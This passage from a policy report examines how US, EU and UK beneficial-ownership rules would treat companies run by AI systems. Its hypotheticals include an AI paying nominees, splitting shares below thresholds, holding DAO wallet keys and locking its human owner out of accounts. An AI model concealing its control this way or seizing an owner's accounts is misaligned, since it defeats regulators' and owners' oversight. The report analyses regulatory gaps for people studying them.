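On a literal reading, Rosa has no nominator, because an AI system is neither an individual nor a legal person. Without a nominator she is not a nominee, so a country's disclosure rule, licence or ban would not cover her. Under the glossary, a nominee shareholder is never the beneficial owner on the basis of the shares held as a nominee, but that rule would not apply to Rosa either. She owns all the shares and no other person has a claim to them, so the register would correctly show her as the beneficial owner.

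The word "indirect" could solve this problem. If somebody gave the AI its goal and can still change that goal, they instruct Rosa through software, much as Nora could instruct Paul through a secretary. FATF's definition fits that person well, but it fits less well for someone who started the system and then lost control of it. The firm that trained the underlying AI model is a poor candidate because it may never have heard of Rosa's company.

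The AI might instead send its instructions in the name of a company, perhaps one of Bayern's memberless LLCs. Rosa would then be a nominee after all, because a legal person can be a nominator. In a country that licenses nominees, she would also have to identify the natural person for whom she ultimately acts, which she could not do.

The rules may still work in practice if Rosa thinks a human writes the emails. She would disclose the name signed on them. An official who tried to verify that name would find nobody, and would have a good reason to ask Rosa who pays her. Without verification, the register would just gain a second useless name.

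### A country's duty towards an ownerless company

Recommendation 24 requires information about beneficial owners but does not expressly say that every company must have a beneficial owner. If none can be found, FATF's rules require identifying anyone who controls the company by other means or, failing that, its senior managing official. A company that has no members and is run by software may have no such controller or official.

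The text can be read strictly or leniently. On the strict reading, a country must be able to identify a natural person behind each of its companies, so it fails the standard if it permits companies that have none. On the lenient reading, a truthful record that nobody qualifies as a beneficial owner is enough. The definition of adequate information favours the strict reading, since such a record does not identify a natural person. But it is odd to fault a country for lacking the details of a person who does not exist, and the lenient reading probably fits the wording better. Under the lenient reading, a country could comply even if its authorities had no one to question.

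The duty to assess risk applies on either reading. A country whose law lets an LLC continue without members has to consider how criminals might use that feature and respond in proportion to the risk. It could dissolve such companies after a fixed period or require them to appoint a human manager. It could also conclude that the risk is small and leave the law alone, but evaluators would then have to decide whether they accepted that conclusion. In the United States, where Bayern's argument is strongest, an adverse finding could not lower the grade for effectiveness, which is already "low", the bottom of the scale.

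## Ownership as the test

The obvious place to look for a company's owner is its list of shareholders. FATF lets countries disregard holdings below a threshold of at most 25%. The United States, the European Union and Britain all use 25%, but word it slightly differently. The American rule, as reproduced in Cadwalader's *Redline of 31 CFR Part 1010* (2025), covers anyone who owns or controls "at least 25 percent" of the ownership interests. The threshold is "25 % or more" in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) and more than 25% in the UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of significant influence or control over companies*. If four friends each hold a quarter of a company, all four are beneficial owners under the American and European wording, but none is under the British wording.

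The European wording does not apply until 10 July 2027. Better Regulation's *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* (2024) gives 9 July 2027 as the last day of the current version. Until then, the test, according to the law firm William Fry, is 25% plus one share for a direct holding and more than 25% for an indirect one. William Fry calls the definition unchanged, but the new wording also covers a person who holds exactly 25%.

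The American test now applies to few companies, because American companies and American owners no longer have to report. In October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the reporting requirement, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Under a separate federal rule in the eCFR, banks also count anyone with 25% or more of a customer's equity as a beneficial owner.

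The three systems also measure ownership differently. Britain counts shares at their nominal value, the face value the company gives them, and applies a separate 25% test to votes. The American rule takes a person's share of the votes or of the company's total value, whichever is greater, and treats options as if the holder had already used them. The European Union also counts rights to profits and to whatever remains when the company closes. Suppose Nora holds non-voting shares that make up 10% of Brightstep's nominal value but carry 90% of its profits. She would be below both British thresholds but above the European one, and probably above the American one too, since her shares would account for most of the company's value.

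### Why a quarter

Most shareholders have little say in what a company does, and a company with thousands of them could hardly report every one. The 25% threshold also has some basis in British company law, where changing a company's articles (its internal rules) takes 75% of the votes, so anyone with more than 25% can block a change.

The European Union accepts that a 25% ownership threshold may be too high for some companies. Member states can tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, which kinds of company carry more risk, for example because of their sector. By 10 July 2029 the Commission must assess whether any of these kinds need a lower threshold. The lower threshold should normally be 15% at most, and must be below 25%. The aim, according to the regulation's preamble, is to dissuade criminals from setting up or infiltrating such companies.

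Knobel argued in 2026 that the threshold leaves out people who matter. A 1% stake in a very profitable company gives no control, but a tax authority might want to know how someone with a low declared income came to own it. A shareholder with 1% can also decide a vote when two others hold 49.5% each and disagree. Any two of the three make a majority, so all three have equal voting power on paper, yet only the two large holders reach the threshold. An AI that directed the 1% holder could have considerable influence over the company without appearing to own any of it.

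### Shares held through other companies

If a person, P, holds 60% of company A, and A holds 40% of company B, multiplying the stakes gives P 24% of B (0.6 × 0.4), just below the threshold. This is a fair measure of P's share of B's profits. But P can outvote everyone else at A, and so decides how A votes its whole 40% of B. A rule based on majority control therefore attributes all 40% to P.

Britain's *Companies Act 2006* uses control to identify indirect shareholdings. A person holds shares indirectly if they have a "majority stake" in the entity that holds them, or in the first of a chain of entities that each have a majority stake in the next. A majority stake usually means most of the votes, but the power to appoint most of the board or to exercise dominant influence can also qualify.

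The European Union will use both methods. The basic rule is to multiply along each chain and add the results. Where ownership and control occur at different layers, a special rule also covers two kinds of people:

- anyone who controls an entity that itself holds at least 25% of the company
- anyone who holds at least 25% of an entity that controls the company

P falls into the first group, so the 24% does not matter. Other chains give different answers, as the table shows. The table covers only shareholdings, in chains where every company between P and B is foreign and unlisted.

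| Chain from P to B | Multiplied share | EU from July 2027 | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P has 60% of A, A has 40% of B | 24% | P counts | P counts, at 40% |
| P has 30% of A, A has 60% of B | 18% | P counts | P does not count |
| P has 30% of each of two companies, each with 50% of B | 15% + 15% = 30% | P counts | P does not count |
| P has 49% of A, A has 49% of B | 24.01% | P does not count | P does not count |

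If the companies in the middle were British, B would name them instead of P, as Brightstep names Calder. The last chain is the most useful to someone who wants to hide. If thousands of small investors held the rest of A and B, P would probably control both companies, even though no stake in the chain was a majority and the product of the stakes was below 25%. Only a test of control could then identify P.

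Multiplication will be new to some member states, and JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* calls it "a significant change". Deloitte Legal explains that German practice requires more than 50% at each level and does not allow multiplication, so the third chain would probably escape the ownership test in Germany now but not after July 2027.

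The American rule counts interests that a person owns or controls through "intermediary entities", but it has no formula for chains of companies. Someone who owns 60% of company A presumably controls A's holding in company B. If the person owns only 30% of A, the rule does not state how much of that holding to attribute to them.

### Companies that own each other

Chains can also turn back on themselves. Suppose P holds 20% of B, A holds the other 80%, and B holds all of A. Call P's total share of B, direct and indirect, s. Because B owns the whole of A, P's share of A is also s. P therefore has 0.2 of B directly and 0.8 × s through A:

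s = 0.2 + 0.8s, so 0.2s = 0.2 and s = 1.

P owns everything. Suppose B pays out £100 in dividends. P receives £20 and A receives £80, which A passes up to B. B pays that out again, and P receives another £16, then £12.80, and so on. Ignoring tax, P's payments add up to £100.

A larger group needs one equation for each company, or s = d + Cs in matrix form, where d lists P's direct holdings and C lists what the companies hold in one another. The solution is s = (I − C)⁻¹d, but the inverse does not exist if some set of companies holds all of its own shares between them. When A and B own each other entirely, the equations reduce to a = b and b = a, where a and b are P's shares of the two companies. Any number satisfies these equations, and they are the same for every choice of P. Adding up dividends instead gives every human a share of zero, since nobody outside the ring receives a payment.

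Even when the equations have a solution, it may mislead about who controls the company. In the first example, P is entitled to all the money but has only 20% of the votes at B. B's directors decide how B votes at A, and A's directors decide how A casts its 80% at B. Unless local law prevents companies from voting such shares, the two boards can keep each other in office against P's wishes. If both boards followed an AI's instructions, P would be the sole economic owner of an AI-controlled company but unable to change how it operated.

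The European regulation has no express rule for ownership loops. P directly holds 20%. Following the loop once adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, which brings the total to 36% and makes P a beneficial owner. If each company could appear only once in a chain, P would stay at 20%. The instruction to take account of "all shareholdings on every level" supports following the loop, and the Commission can settle the question in guidelines with worked examples. If two companies own each other entirely, neither method identifies a beneficial owner.

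British law generally forbids a subsidiary to hold shares in its parent, so neither ring should include a British company, but a foreign ring could still own one. If foreign company B owns a British shop, and A and B own each other, the shop must look for someone with a majority stake in B, which leads to A, and then in A, which leads back to B. It would have to report that it had found nobody. The same is true if P holds 20% of B, because that is not a majority stake. The American rule does not address loops either.

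A diagram would immediately expose either ring. The European Commission's *Description of ownership and control structure* (2025) calls for a chart of the companies that own or control an entity, or proof that its ownership is too dispersed for anyone to have a controlling interest. A ring could not pass as dispersed ownership. But the chart would only help an official see that a human owner was missing.

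### Dividing the shares

Owners can stay below the threshold without using foreign companies. If five people hold 20% each, none of them has to be named in any of the three systems. In Britain, the same is true of four people with 25% each. Lowering the threshold to 15% would not make this much harder, since seven equal holders would have about 14.3% each.

If an AI pays Rosa £200 a month to hold all the shares in its company, it could instead split the shares equally among five people like her for £1,000 a month and have no reportable shareholder. Staying below the reporting threshold does not require anything as elaborate as Bayern's scheme of 1,000 paid members.

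The main defence is to treat people who act together as one. Under the British guidance, *Register of people with significant control*, shareholders who arrange to exercise their rights jointly in a predetermined way each count as holding the total. Five friends who had agreed to vote as a block would each count as holding 100%, and the company would have to report all five. The agreement need not be legally binding, and even a custom can count.

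Five nominees who had never heard of one another would be harder to cover, because each would follow emailed instructions from the same AI without arranging anything with the others. The guidance also treats voting rights as belonging to whoever controls them, but only if that is another person, and an AI is not a person. The company might still notice, because the guidance tells it to consider whether voting patterns suggest that shareholders are acting together, and five strangers who always voted the same way would be a good reason to ask questions. But if an AI ran the company, that AI would probably be the one checking the voting patterns.

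Knobel wants authorities to treat any company that claims to have no beneficial owner as high risk, and to identify and investigate all its shareholders. That would identify Rosa and her four colleagues. It would also cover many ordinary firms, such as a practice with six equal partners, so investigators would need a way to choose among them.

### Holders without an owner

An AI system cannot hold the shares itself. Open Ownership notes that the legal owner of shares has to be a natural or legal person, and an AI is neither. Some American states have passed bills to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. If the law let an AI own shares, its name would still not appear on a register of beneficial owners, because beneficial owners must be natural persons. The registers could even become less informative, because the AI would no longer need Rosa and her name would disappear from the shareholder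 list.

For now, the AI needs a legal person to hold the shares, preferably one without owners. The foundation is the oldest kind. In the EU, a foundation does little to hide the people behind it, because the new regulation drops the percentage test for foundations and identifies beneficial owners by their role. They are the founders, the members of the management and supervisory bodies, the beneficiaries and anyone else in control. If the foundation holds at least 25% of a company, all these people are also beneficial owners of the company. Founders are included even after they leave, so someone who set up a foundation and handed its decisions to an AI would still have to appear in the register, though they might know nothing about the foundation's current business.

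Britain has no such list for a foreign foundation that owns a British company. The company has to look for someone with a majority stake in the foundation, and there may be no such person on a board whose members each have one vote. The American rule attributes shares held by trusts "or similar arrangements" to a trustee who can dispose of the assets, to certain beneficiaries and to a founder who can take the assets back. The rule does not specify whether a foundation counts as a similar arrangement.

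Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) usually vote with digital tokens, and software on a blockchain counts the votes and carries out the result. Wyoming recognises DAOs as legal entities, including ones that are "algorithmically managed", and the Marshall Islands passed its own statute for them in 2022. A DAO with legal personality can own shares in an ordinary company.

If 5,000 people held equal numbers of tokens in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), none would come near the threshold. One digital wallet might hold 30%, but a register must list a person's name, and a wallet has only an address. Whoever has the wallet's cryptographic key can vote, and an AI agent can hold a key. A court might refuse to accept that the agent owned the tokens, but the software would still count its votes. An AI may therefore be able to exercise an owner's powers in a DAO that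 it could not exercise openly as a shareholder in an ordinary company. Open Ownership warns that authorities elsewhere may have to apply their disclosure rules to DAOs that could not have been created under their own law.

When a memberless company holds another company's shares, the ownership calculation identifies no beneficial owner, because every chain ends at a company with no owner. Under the European regulation, the company whose shares are held must state that it has no beneficial owner or cannot determine one, justify that statement, and give details of its senior managers. In Britain, it must report within 14 days that nobody meets the conditions. A company owned equally by five people must report the same thing, so the British statement does not distinguish an ordinary family business from a company that no human owns.

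The Tax Justice Network proposes to count any human who benefits from an AI-controlled company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends. This test could identify a founder who gave up all the shares but still drew an income. It would identify nobody if the company kept its profits or spent them on computing power.

### The five companies under the ownership test

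Amir meets the ownership test everywhere because he holds 100% of his company. The Tax Justice Network calls treating such a founder as the beneficial owner a possible legal "shortcut", since the law can hold him responsible even though he has no real influence over the decisions. Holding him responsible may be more useful than accurately recording who makes the decisions.

Rosa also holds 100%, and all three systems share the gap in FATF's definition of a nominee. The American exception covers a nominee who acts for "another individual". In the European definition, the person giving instructions is a natural person or a legal entity. Under the British guidance, the person to identify is "the person for whom the nominee is acting". On a literal reading, Rosa is still the beneficial owner in all three.

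The company with no members has no owners to count. Daniel Marsh satisfies the test because a calculation of percentages takes the names on the share list as given. The hundred companies satisfy it too. Each calculation would correctly show a different owner with 100%, because it traces the ownership of one company upwards and adds together each person's holdings in it, without comparing that company with the other 99.

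## Control as the test, and the manager named when no owner is found

A person can run a company without owning shares in it, so the American, European and British rules also treat anyone who controls a company as a beneficial owner. This looks like a better test for AI than counting shares because it depends on who makes the decisions, but under all three sets of rules only a human being can be a beneficial owner.

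### The American test

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, wrote the American test, which it calls substantial control. The test survives in FinCEN's *Final Rule* (2026) for the few companies that still have to report. In the text that Cadwalader reproduces, an individual has substantial control in any of four situations:

1. They serve as a senior officer, meaning the president, chief executive, chief financial officer, chief operating officer, general counsel or anyone who does a similar job under another title.
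2. They have authority to appoint or remove a senior officer or most of the board.
3. They direct, determine or substantially influence the company's important decisions.
4. They have "any other form of substantial control".

The rule's examples of important decisions include selling the company's main assets, merging or dissolving it, borrowing heavily, choosing its lines of business, setting senior officers' pay, signing or ending significant contracts and rewriting its governing documents. This list is useful for deciding whether an AI runs a company. Software that picks the products, takes out the loans and signs the lease makes several of these decisions, unlike software that just reorders stock.

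FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), which explains the original rule, uses an imaginary cement company to show who counts as a beneficial owner. Sarah and Skyler own half each and hold the top two posts. Nathan has managed the business from day to day for forty years. He hires the floor staff, runs the payroll and signs cheques below $5,000, but he cannot make major purchases or set the company's direction. Only Sarah and Skyler are beneficial owners, and that would not change if an AI took over Nathan's job.

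A senior officer qualifies as a beneficial owner by position alone. In another of FinCEN's examples, a man becomes a beneficial owner of his family's farming company when he becomes its president, although his relatives hold all the shares. A president who signs whatever an AI produces would qualify in the same way, so reporting that president as a person in substantial control would be accurate under the rule, even though the software made every decision.

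Influence over decisions is a broader ground. It can cover someone under sanctions who tells an adviser to set up a company and keep their name off the papers. FinCEN's draft rule covered influence over important matters "affecting" the company. Critics pointed out that customers and suppliers affect a company too, and FinCEN narrowed the final rule to decisions "made by" the company.

The catch-all is for unusual structures and for people who design their affairs to avoid the other three grounds. FinCEN mentions decentralised autonomous organisations as one possible use. An AI-controlled company is also an unusual structure, but the catch-all, like the rest of the test, applies only to individuals, so it cannot make the AI itself reportable. It might cover a human with an unusual form of control over the company, such as the only person who knows the password to its AI.

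Two of the five exceptions could matter for a company run by software. One is the nominee exception, which on a literal reading does not cover Rosa. The other exempts employees whose control comes only from their job, unless they are senior officers. Suppose a company has a president who never comes in and employs a technician, Priya, to look after its AI and adjust its settings. The report would name the president and could leave out Priya, even though an investigator would learn far more from her.

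### Control in the European Union and Britain

The European Union regulation that applies from July 2027 defines control as "the possibility to exercise, directly or indirectly, significant influence and impose relevant decisions". Anyone with more than half the shares has control through ownership. "Control via other means" always includes the power to:

- cast most of the votes, alone or with people acting in concert
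- appoint or remove most of the board
- use relevant veto or decision rights attached to a share
- decide how to distribute profits, or make decisions that shift the company's assets

Control can also come from informal agreements, family relationships or nominee arrangements. A company has to look for control via other means even if it has already found a majority shareholder.

The power over profits and assets probably doesn't extend to ordinary directors, though a literal reading might include them. The regulation has a separate procedure for naming managers when a company has no beneficial owner, and companies would hardly ever need it if managing the money made someone a beneficial owner.

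HSF Kramer's *Draft updated statutory guidance on the PSC regime* describes British law's five tests for identifying a person with significant control. Three concern shares, votes and the power to appoint the board. The fourth covers anyone with "significant influence or control" over the company, whether they use that power or merely have a right to it, and the fifth extends this to people behind trusts and some partnerships. According to the UK government's guidance, a person who can direct a company's activities has control, and a person who can ensure that it generally does what they want has significant influence. Neither needs to be seeking a profit. RPC expects the fourth test to apply only in limited circumstances.

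The guidance treats shadow directors as people with significant influence or control. The Companies Act defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. If Helen signs whatever Nora sends her, Nora is a shadow director of the shoe shop. The guidance goes further than the Act by also covering an outsider whom the board regularly consults and whose views influence its decisions, and a founder who has few shares left but whose voting advice the other shareholders almost always follow.

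Lawyers, accountants, lenders, customers and suppliers do not qualify merely because of those roles. Neither does a director, even a sole director, so an ordinary managing director would be a beneficial owner under the American test but not under the British one. The exception may not apply if the role differs materially from the usual one, or if the person also has other kinds of power. For example, a director might own a patent that the business depends on and use it to get their way.

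An AI that emailed Rosa her instructions would plainly be a shadow director if it were human. It would probably also meet the American test, by determining the company's important decisions, and the European one. These definitions fit an AI controller quite well in what it does, but they exclude it because it is not a natural person, and they do not substitute the nearest human.

### Knobel's argument

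That gap is the basis of Knobel's claim that AI could make beneficial ownership obsolete. The Tax Justice Network article on AI-controlled companies sets out the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. A beneficial owner is a human who ultimately owns or controls the company.
2. A human who fixes a company's decisions in advance still controls it. The author of the gold-trading smart contract is in much the same position as someone who sets up a trust and leaves instructions for running it.
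3. An AI with substantial autonomy makes decisions that even its developers cannot always predict, explain or control.
4. The company's founder, especially one with no technical background who simply paid for the AI, has no actual influence over those decisions.
5. The founder is therefore not a beneficial owner on the ground of control.

The founder might still count as an owner of shares. But the article also describes a case in which someone asks an open-source AI to make money, and the AI decides by itself to set up companies. The person who made the request may own no part of them.

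The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Boards appoint chief executives whose decisions they cannot predict and sometimes cannot explain, but they still have influence because they can set goals, ask questions and dismiss the chief executive. A shareholder can sack the manager of a shoe shop without knowing how to make shoes. The definition of AI that the article borrows from Determann is also too weak to support the fourth step. It describes systems that developers cannot always control "with certainty", but developers could still have a great deal of influence over such systems.

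The contrast with smart contracts is also less clear than it first appears. The author of the gold-trading program knows its rule but not next month's gold price, so does not know what it will buy. If nobody can alter the program once it is running, the author may have less power over the company than the founder of one whose AI accepts new instructions every morning. Fixed code makes a company's behaviour easier to explain, but does not necessarily leave a human in charge.

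Knobel's conclusion is more convincing if the founder cannot intervene, as with Bayern's departed founder. If the founder could intervene but never does, the answer depends on whether the law counts an unused power as control.

### An unused power to dismiss the AI

Amir has never overruled his AI, but he could replace it tomorrow. The British guidance is the clearest about unused powers like this one. A right to exercise significant influence or control can make someone reportable "regardless of whether or not they actually exercise that right". The UK government's examples include an absolute right to appoint or remove the chief executive, meaning one that can be used without consulting anyone else. The right to replace software that does a chief executive's job is not among the examples, but it is hard to see why it should count for less.

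The European definition leads to the same result for Amir, since it refers to the "possibility" of control. But it also requires the power to impose decisions, which could exclude someone who can only switch the AI off. For example, an engineer at the data centre who can cut the power to the AI's server can stop the company from deciding anything, but cannot make it decide to sell umbrellas. A veto automatically counts as control only if it is attached to a share. Amir can do more than the engineer, because he can appoint a new manager and tell that manager what to sell.

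The American text is less direct, because it applies to an individual who "exercises" substantial control. Some companies and lawyers complained that the draft focused on the potential to control a company and not on actual control. One sentence in the draft treated the right or ability to exercise substantial control as equivalent to exercising it. FinCEN removed that sentence from the final rule, but described it as "redundant".

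A federal rule on foreign investment, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, defines control as a power "whether or not exercised". The ownership rule lacks those words, so a lawyer for an inactive owner could argue that unused power does not count. That argument is weak because of FinCEN's stated reason for the deletion, and because a person with the authority to appoint or remove senior officers qualifies even without using it.

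But the rule defines a senior officer as an individual, so authority to dismiss an AI is not quite authority to remove a senior officer. Amir still qualifies because he could replace the AI with a human president. Someone who could turn off the AI but not choose its replacement would have to qualify through influence over important decisions or through the catch-all.

FATF's phrase "ultimate effective control" could mean control that would work if somebody used it, or only control that somebody does use.

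A legal power may also have little effect in practice. If the AI changes the passwords to Amir's online shop and bank account, he can probably recover both, because a bank will normally deal with a company's sole owner once he proves who he is. But if the company's money is in a digital wallet and only the AI has the key, Amir may be unable to recover it. He would keep his right to run the company, so the British register should still name him. It is debatable whether he would still have the "possibility" of imposing decisions under the European text, but his shares would make him a beneficial owner anyway.

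### The prompt, the operator and the developer

Other people may have power over an AI without owning any part of the company it runs. One is the person who writes the prompt, the instructions that the AI works from. A prompt as short as "sell phone cases online, never borrow more than £10,000 and reinvest the profits" settles the company's line of business, the limit on its debt and what happens to its profits, each of which matters under at least one of the three control tests.

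If the author can still change the prompt and the AI obeys it, there is a strong case that the author is a beneficial owner in all three systems. An author who wrote the prompt once, for a fee, and then lost access is more like a solicitor who drafted the company's articles. The British guidance excludes people who only give professional advice, and FinCEN does not expect ordinary professional services from an independent firm to amount to substantial influence.

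The same distinction applies to the person who asked an open-source AI to make money. If the AI still reads that person's messages, they could tell it to close its companies or hand over the profits. That would give them control without ownership. They might not even know that the companies existed, in which case they could hardly correct the register. The company must file the entry, so its accuracy would depend on the AI naming the human who could shut it down.

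Another candidate is the operator, the business that runs the AI on its own servers and sells access to it. It can suspend the service and may be able to change how the AI behaves. Under the British guidance, a supplier does not usually control its customers. The European articles on control contain no such exception, but an operator that can only withdraw its service cannot impose decisions. If an operator secretly rewrote the AI's goals to steer its customers' companies, however, each of the three tests could apply to the people responsible. Operators are usually companies themselves, so an investigator would then have to work out which human was in charge of the operator.

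The developer that trained the underlying model has some influence on every answer the model gives. But if such general influence counted as control, the same few executives would appear in the entries of thousands of companies, and their names would not help anyone find out who ran a phone-case business.

Sometimes none of these people will qualify. The company may have no human owner, the author of the prompt may be gone, and the operator may know only that somebody pays the bill. The three systems handle this case quite differently.

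### When no owner can be found

FATF gives banks and other obliged entities an order of steps for identifying the people behind a corporate customer:

1. Identify any human with a controlling ownership interest.
2. If there is none, or if it is doubtful whether that person is the real beneficial owner, identify any human who controls the company by other means.
3. If there is still nobody, identify the senior managing official, the top manager of the company.

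Suppose five cousins own a furniture business in equal shares, vote independently, and have hired a chief executive called Marta. No cousin reaches the 25% threshold and nobody controls the company by other means, so the bank records Marta in place of an owner. Under FATF's glossary, the bank should record her as chief executive, and this step does not change the definition of a beneficial owner.

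The order of the steps can matter when an AI controls a company. If Rosa's name is on all the shares and a bank has no reason to doubt her, the bank can stop at the first step and never ask who sends her emails. The new European regulation requires a company to investigate ownership and control in parallel, so it can't stop at ownership. The question about the emails would then come up, but Rosa's company would be the one answering it.

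Under the European Union regulation, a company can report its managers instead of an owner if it has exhausted every means of identification and found nobody, or if it has "substantial and justified uncertainty" about the people it found. It must give its reasons, keep a record of its search and identify all its senior managing officials. These are the executive members of its management body and anyone else who runs the company from day to day and answers to that body. The company gives the register the same identity details for Marta as it would for an owner, but no description of a beneficial interest, because she has none.

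This will be clearer than the fourth anti-money-laundering directive, which the regulation replaces on this point. The directive's definition of a beneficial owner includes senior managing officials, so a national register that follows its wording can list Marta as a beneficial owner of a business in which she holds no shares.

Britain has no equivalent step. The cousins' company would file a statement that nobody meets the conditions, and being a director would not by itself make Marta qualify. If she sits on the board, the ordinary company register still lists her as a director. The Companies Act requires every company to have at least one human director, so a reader can always find a person's name, but not in the part of the register meant to show who has control.

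The American rule has no fallback because it hardly needs one. As a senior officer, Marta is a beneficial owner in her own right, and FinCEN expects every reporting company to name at least one person as having substantial control. The separate American rule for banks, in the eCFR, also requires a bank to identify any owner with 25% or more and, in every case, one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing the company, such as an executive officer. Both count as beneficial owners. FinCEN declined to copy the one-person limit into its own rule because a company could name one controller and leave out the rest.

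An American report contains each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document, but not why they qualify. A reader who found Marta in it could not tell whether she founded the furniture business or joined it last month. The European statement about the same company shows that it looked for an owner and found none, and gives a reason that an official can test. This would be particularly useful if the company were a tiny seller of phone cases, which would normally have no trouble working out who owned it.

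It is hard to judge how much suspicion such a statement deserves, because there are few figures on how many companies report no beneficial owner, or only a manager. Figures from different countries would also be hard to compare. The American figure should be close to zero, since almost any company has a senior officer to report, while the British figure would include every family firm like the cousins'. By 10 October 2027, EU member states must tell the Commission whether any of their legal entities other than ordinary companies need the manager procedure because of their form. That will produce a list of entity types but won't show how many entities use the procedure.

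The manager procedure also relies on the company having a human manager. With an executive seat on the board, Rosa would satisfy the European definition even if she only forwarded emails. If no human holds such a position, the company has nobody to list, and the article on this procedure provides no further step.

### The five companies under the control test

The table shows what a truthful filing would contain for each test case except Daniel Marsh's company, whose filing is false. The assumption is that no human behind the AI can still direct it. The American column covers only foreign companies that still have to report, and only people who are not American. For Britain and the EU, the third row concerns a local company whose only shareholder is a memberless company.

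| Company | United States | European Union from July 2027 | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir's | Amir | Amir | Amir |
| Rosa's | Rosa | Rosa | Rosa |
| Memberless | Any human senior officer, otherwise nobody | A statement that there is no beneficial owner, with reasons and any human managers | A statement that nobody meets the conditions |
| Daniel Marsh's | "Daniel Marsh" | "Daniel Marsh" | "Daniel Marsh" |
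| The hundred companies | A different person for each | A different person for each | A different person for each |

The results are much better if a human can still give the AI orders. That person controls Rosa's company and belongs on the record. Under the American rule, Rosa could be left off the record, since she would be a nominee for another individual. The same person would control all hundred companies, so truthful filings would show one name a hundred times, a connection that adding up shareholdings could never reveal. But a person who has deliberately used a hundred different names is unlikely to file truthfully.

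If there is no such human, the control test adds little to the ownership test for Amir and Rosa. Under the UK government's guidance, a company need not separately report significant influence or control for someone who already qualifies through shares, votes or power over the board. Amir's British entry would therefore not list significant influence or control.

Rosa's entry could be identical to Amir's, and on the literal reading it would be just as true. She holds all the votes, so she could ignore the next email, appoint a new director and keep the business. She has these rights even if she does not realise it. Because she receives £200 a month, the Tax Justice Network's benefit test might also identify her.

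The law has good reason to count powers that people do not use, because many owners would otherwise claim to have ignored their businesses to stay off the register. But this means a register cannot distinguish a person who makes a company's decisions from one who merely could, so a shopkeeper who chose every phone case herself would have the same entry as Amir.

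## Who must file under the US Corporate Transparency Act

In 2024 the Corporate Transparency Act required a small company formed in Delaware to tell the federal government which human beings owned or controlled it. Congress has not repealed the Act, but the Treasury has since used a power in it to exempt every company formed in the United States from filing.

### The law Congress passed

The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto of that bill. Republicans and Democrats supported the Act. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports that Marco Rubio, then a senator and now Trump's secretary of state, called it the most significant law against corruption and money laundering in decades. Holland & Knight's *What Happened To FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act?* explains that privately held American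 companies did not previously have to identify their actual owners. The Act required them to report their owners to a non-public database that law enforcement, intelligence and national security agencies could search.

FinCEN issued the detailed rule on 30 September 2022. It applied to corporations, LLCs and similar entities created by filing a document with a state, and to foreign companies registered to do business in one. The Act exempts 23 kinds of entity. Many, such as banks, insurers and companies listed on a stock exchange, already answer to another regulator. A large operating company is exempt if it has more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, a physical office there and more than $5 million a year in American sales. Subsidiaries of most exempt entities are also exempt, as are some dormant companies formed before 2020.

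A phone-case business run by an AI would probably have had to file under these rules. If it hired only freelancers, it would fail the employee test for the exemption however much it sold. But if an AI took over the important decisions at a factory with 200 workers, the factory would have stayed exempt. The exemption makes sense for a law aimed at empty shells, since a business with staff and premises is hard to hide, but it is less suited to finding out who or what runs a business.

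### Filing starts and stops

Companies began to file on 1 January 2024, and those that already existed had a year to do it. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, put the number that had to report at about 32 million. Opponents sued, and the duty to file then went on and off several times in three months. The sequence below combines the accounts of Land Line's *BOI reporting* and Morrison Foerster:

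- On 3 December 2024 a federal court in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, four weeks before the deadline for existing companies.
- On 23 December an appeals court restored the duty to file. Three days later a different panel of the same court suspended it again.
- On 23 January 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the Texas order, but this changed little because a second court's nationwide order was still in force.
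- On 18 February the second court suspended its own order, and FinCEN announced that companies had to file after all.
- On 2 March the Treasury said it would not penalise American citizens or companies that failed to file.

The last announcement came a day after the comedian Terrence K. Williams begged Elon Musk on X to have the rule scrapped and Musk replied, "I can look into it." Democrats in Congress suspect that Musk was behind the decision. The main evidence for their suspicion is the timing, since the Treasury did not answer when CBS News asked whether Musk had contacted it.

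American companies had filed about 15 million reports by then, according to Treasury figures cited by CBS News. That is a little under half the number of companies expected to report, although the two counts are not quite comparable because a company may file again when its details change. For most of the weeks around the deadline, the courts had told companies that they did not need to file, so the shortfall should not be read as mass defiance.

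### What is left of the duty to file

FinCEN published the new policy as an interim rule on 26 March 2025 and made it permanent with a final rule on 14 August 2026. A company formed in the United States does not have to report, whatever its size, structure or ownership. A Delaware LLC is therefore exempt even if its only owner is a Portuguese citizen who has never visited America.

Foreign companies still have to report if they register to do business in a state. Within 30 days of registering, they must give FinCEN their legal and trade names, address, place of formation and tax number, along with details of their beneficial owners. But they leave out any owner who is a "US person", a term from tax law that covers American citizens and residents. A foreign company with only American owners therefore files a report that names no owners. A truthful report from a foreign memberless company with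 no human in control would also name none, so an official might have trouble telling the two reports apart.

Bisanz and colleagues put the number of companies still covered at about 20,000. The states that sued in October say it is under 30,000. Either figure is less than one in a thousand of the original 32 million. According to Land Line, the states also argue in their complaint that a foreign company can easily avoid filing by creating an American subsidiary and doing its American business through that. The rule's wording appears to allow this, since the subsidiary would be a domestic company.

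FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected about American companies and US persons. It will identify US persons by the documents they supplied, such as an American passport or driving licence. Bisanz and colleagues explain that FinCEN expects to do this only once and will not delete information about US persons in filings made after 10 February 2027. If Amir formed his company in Wyoming in 2024 and reported truthfully, the database might link him to it now, but would not after the deletion.

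### The dispute over collecting names

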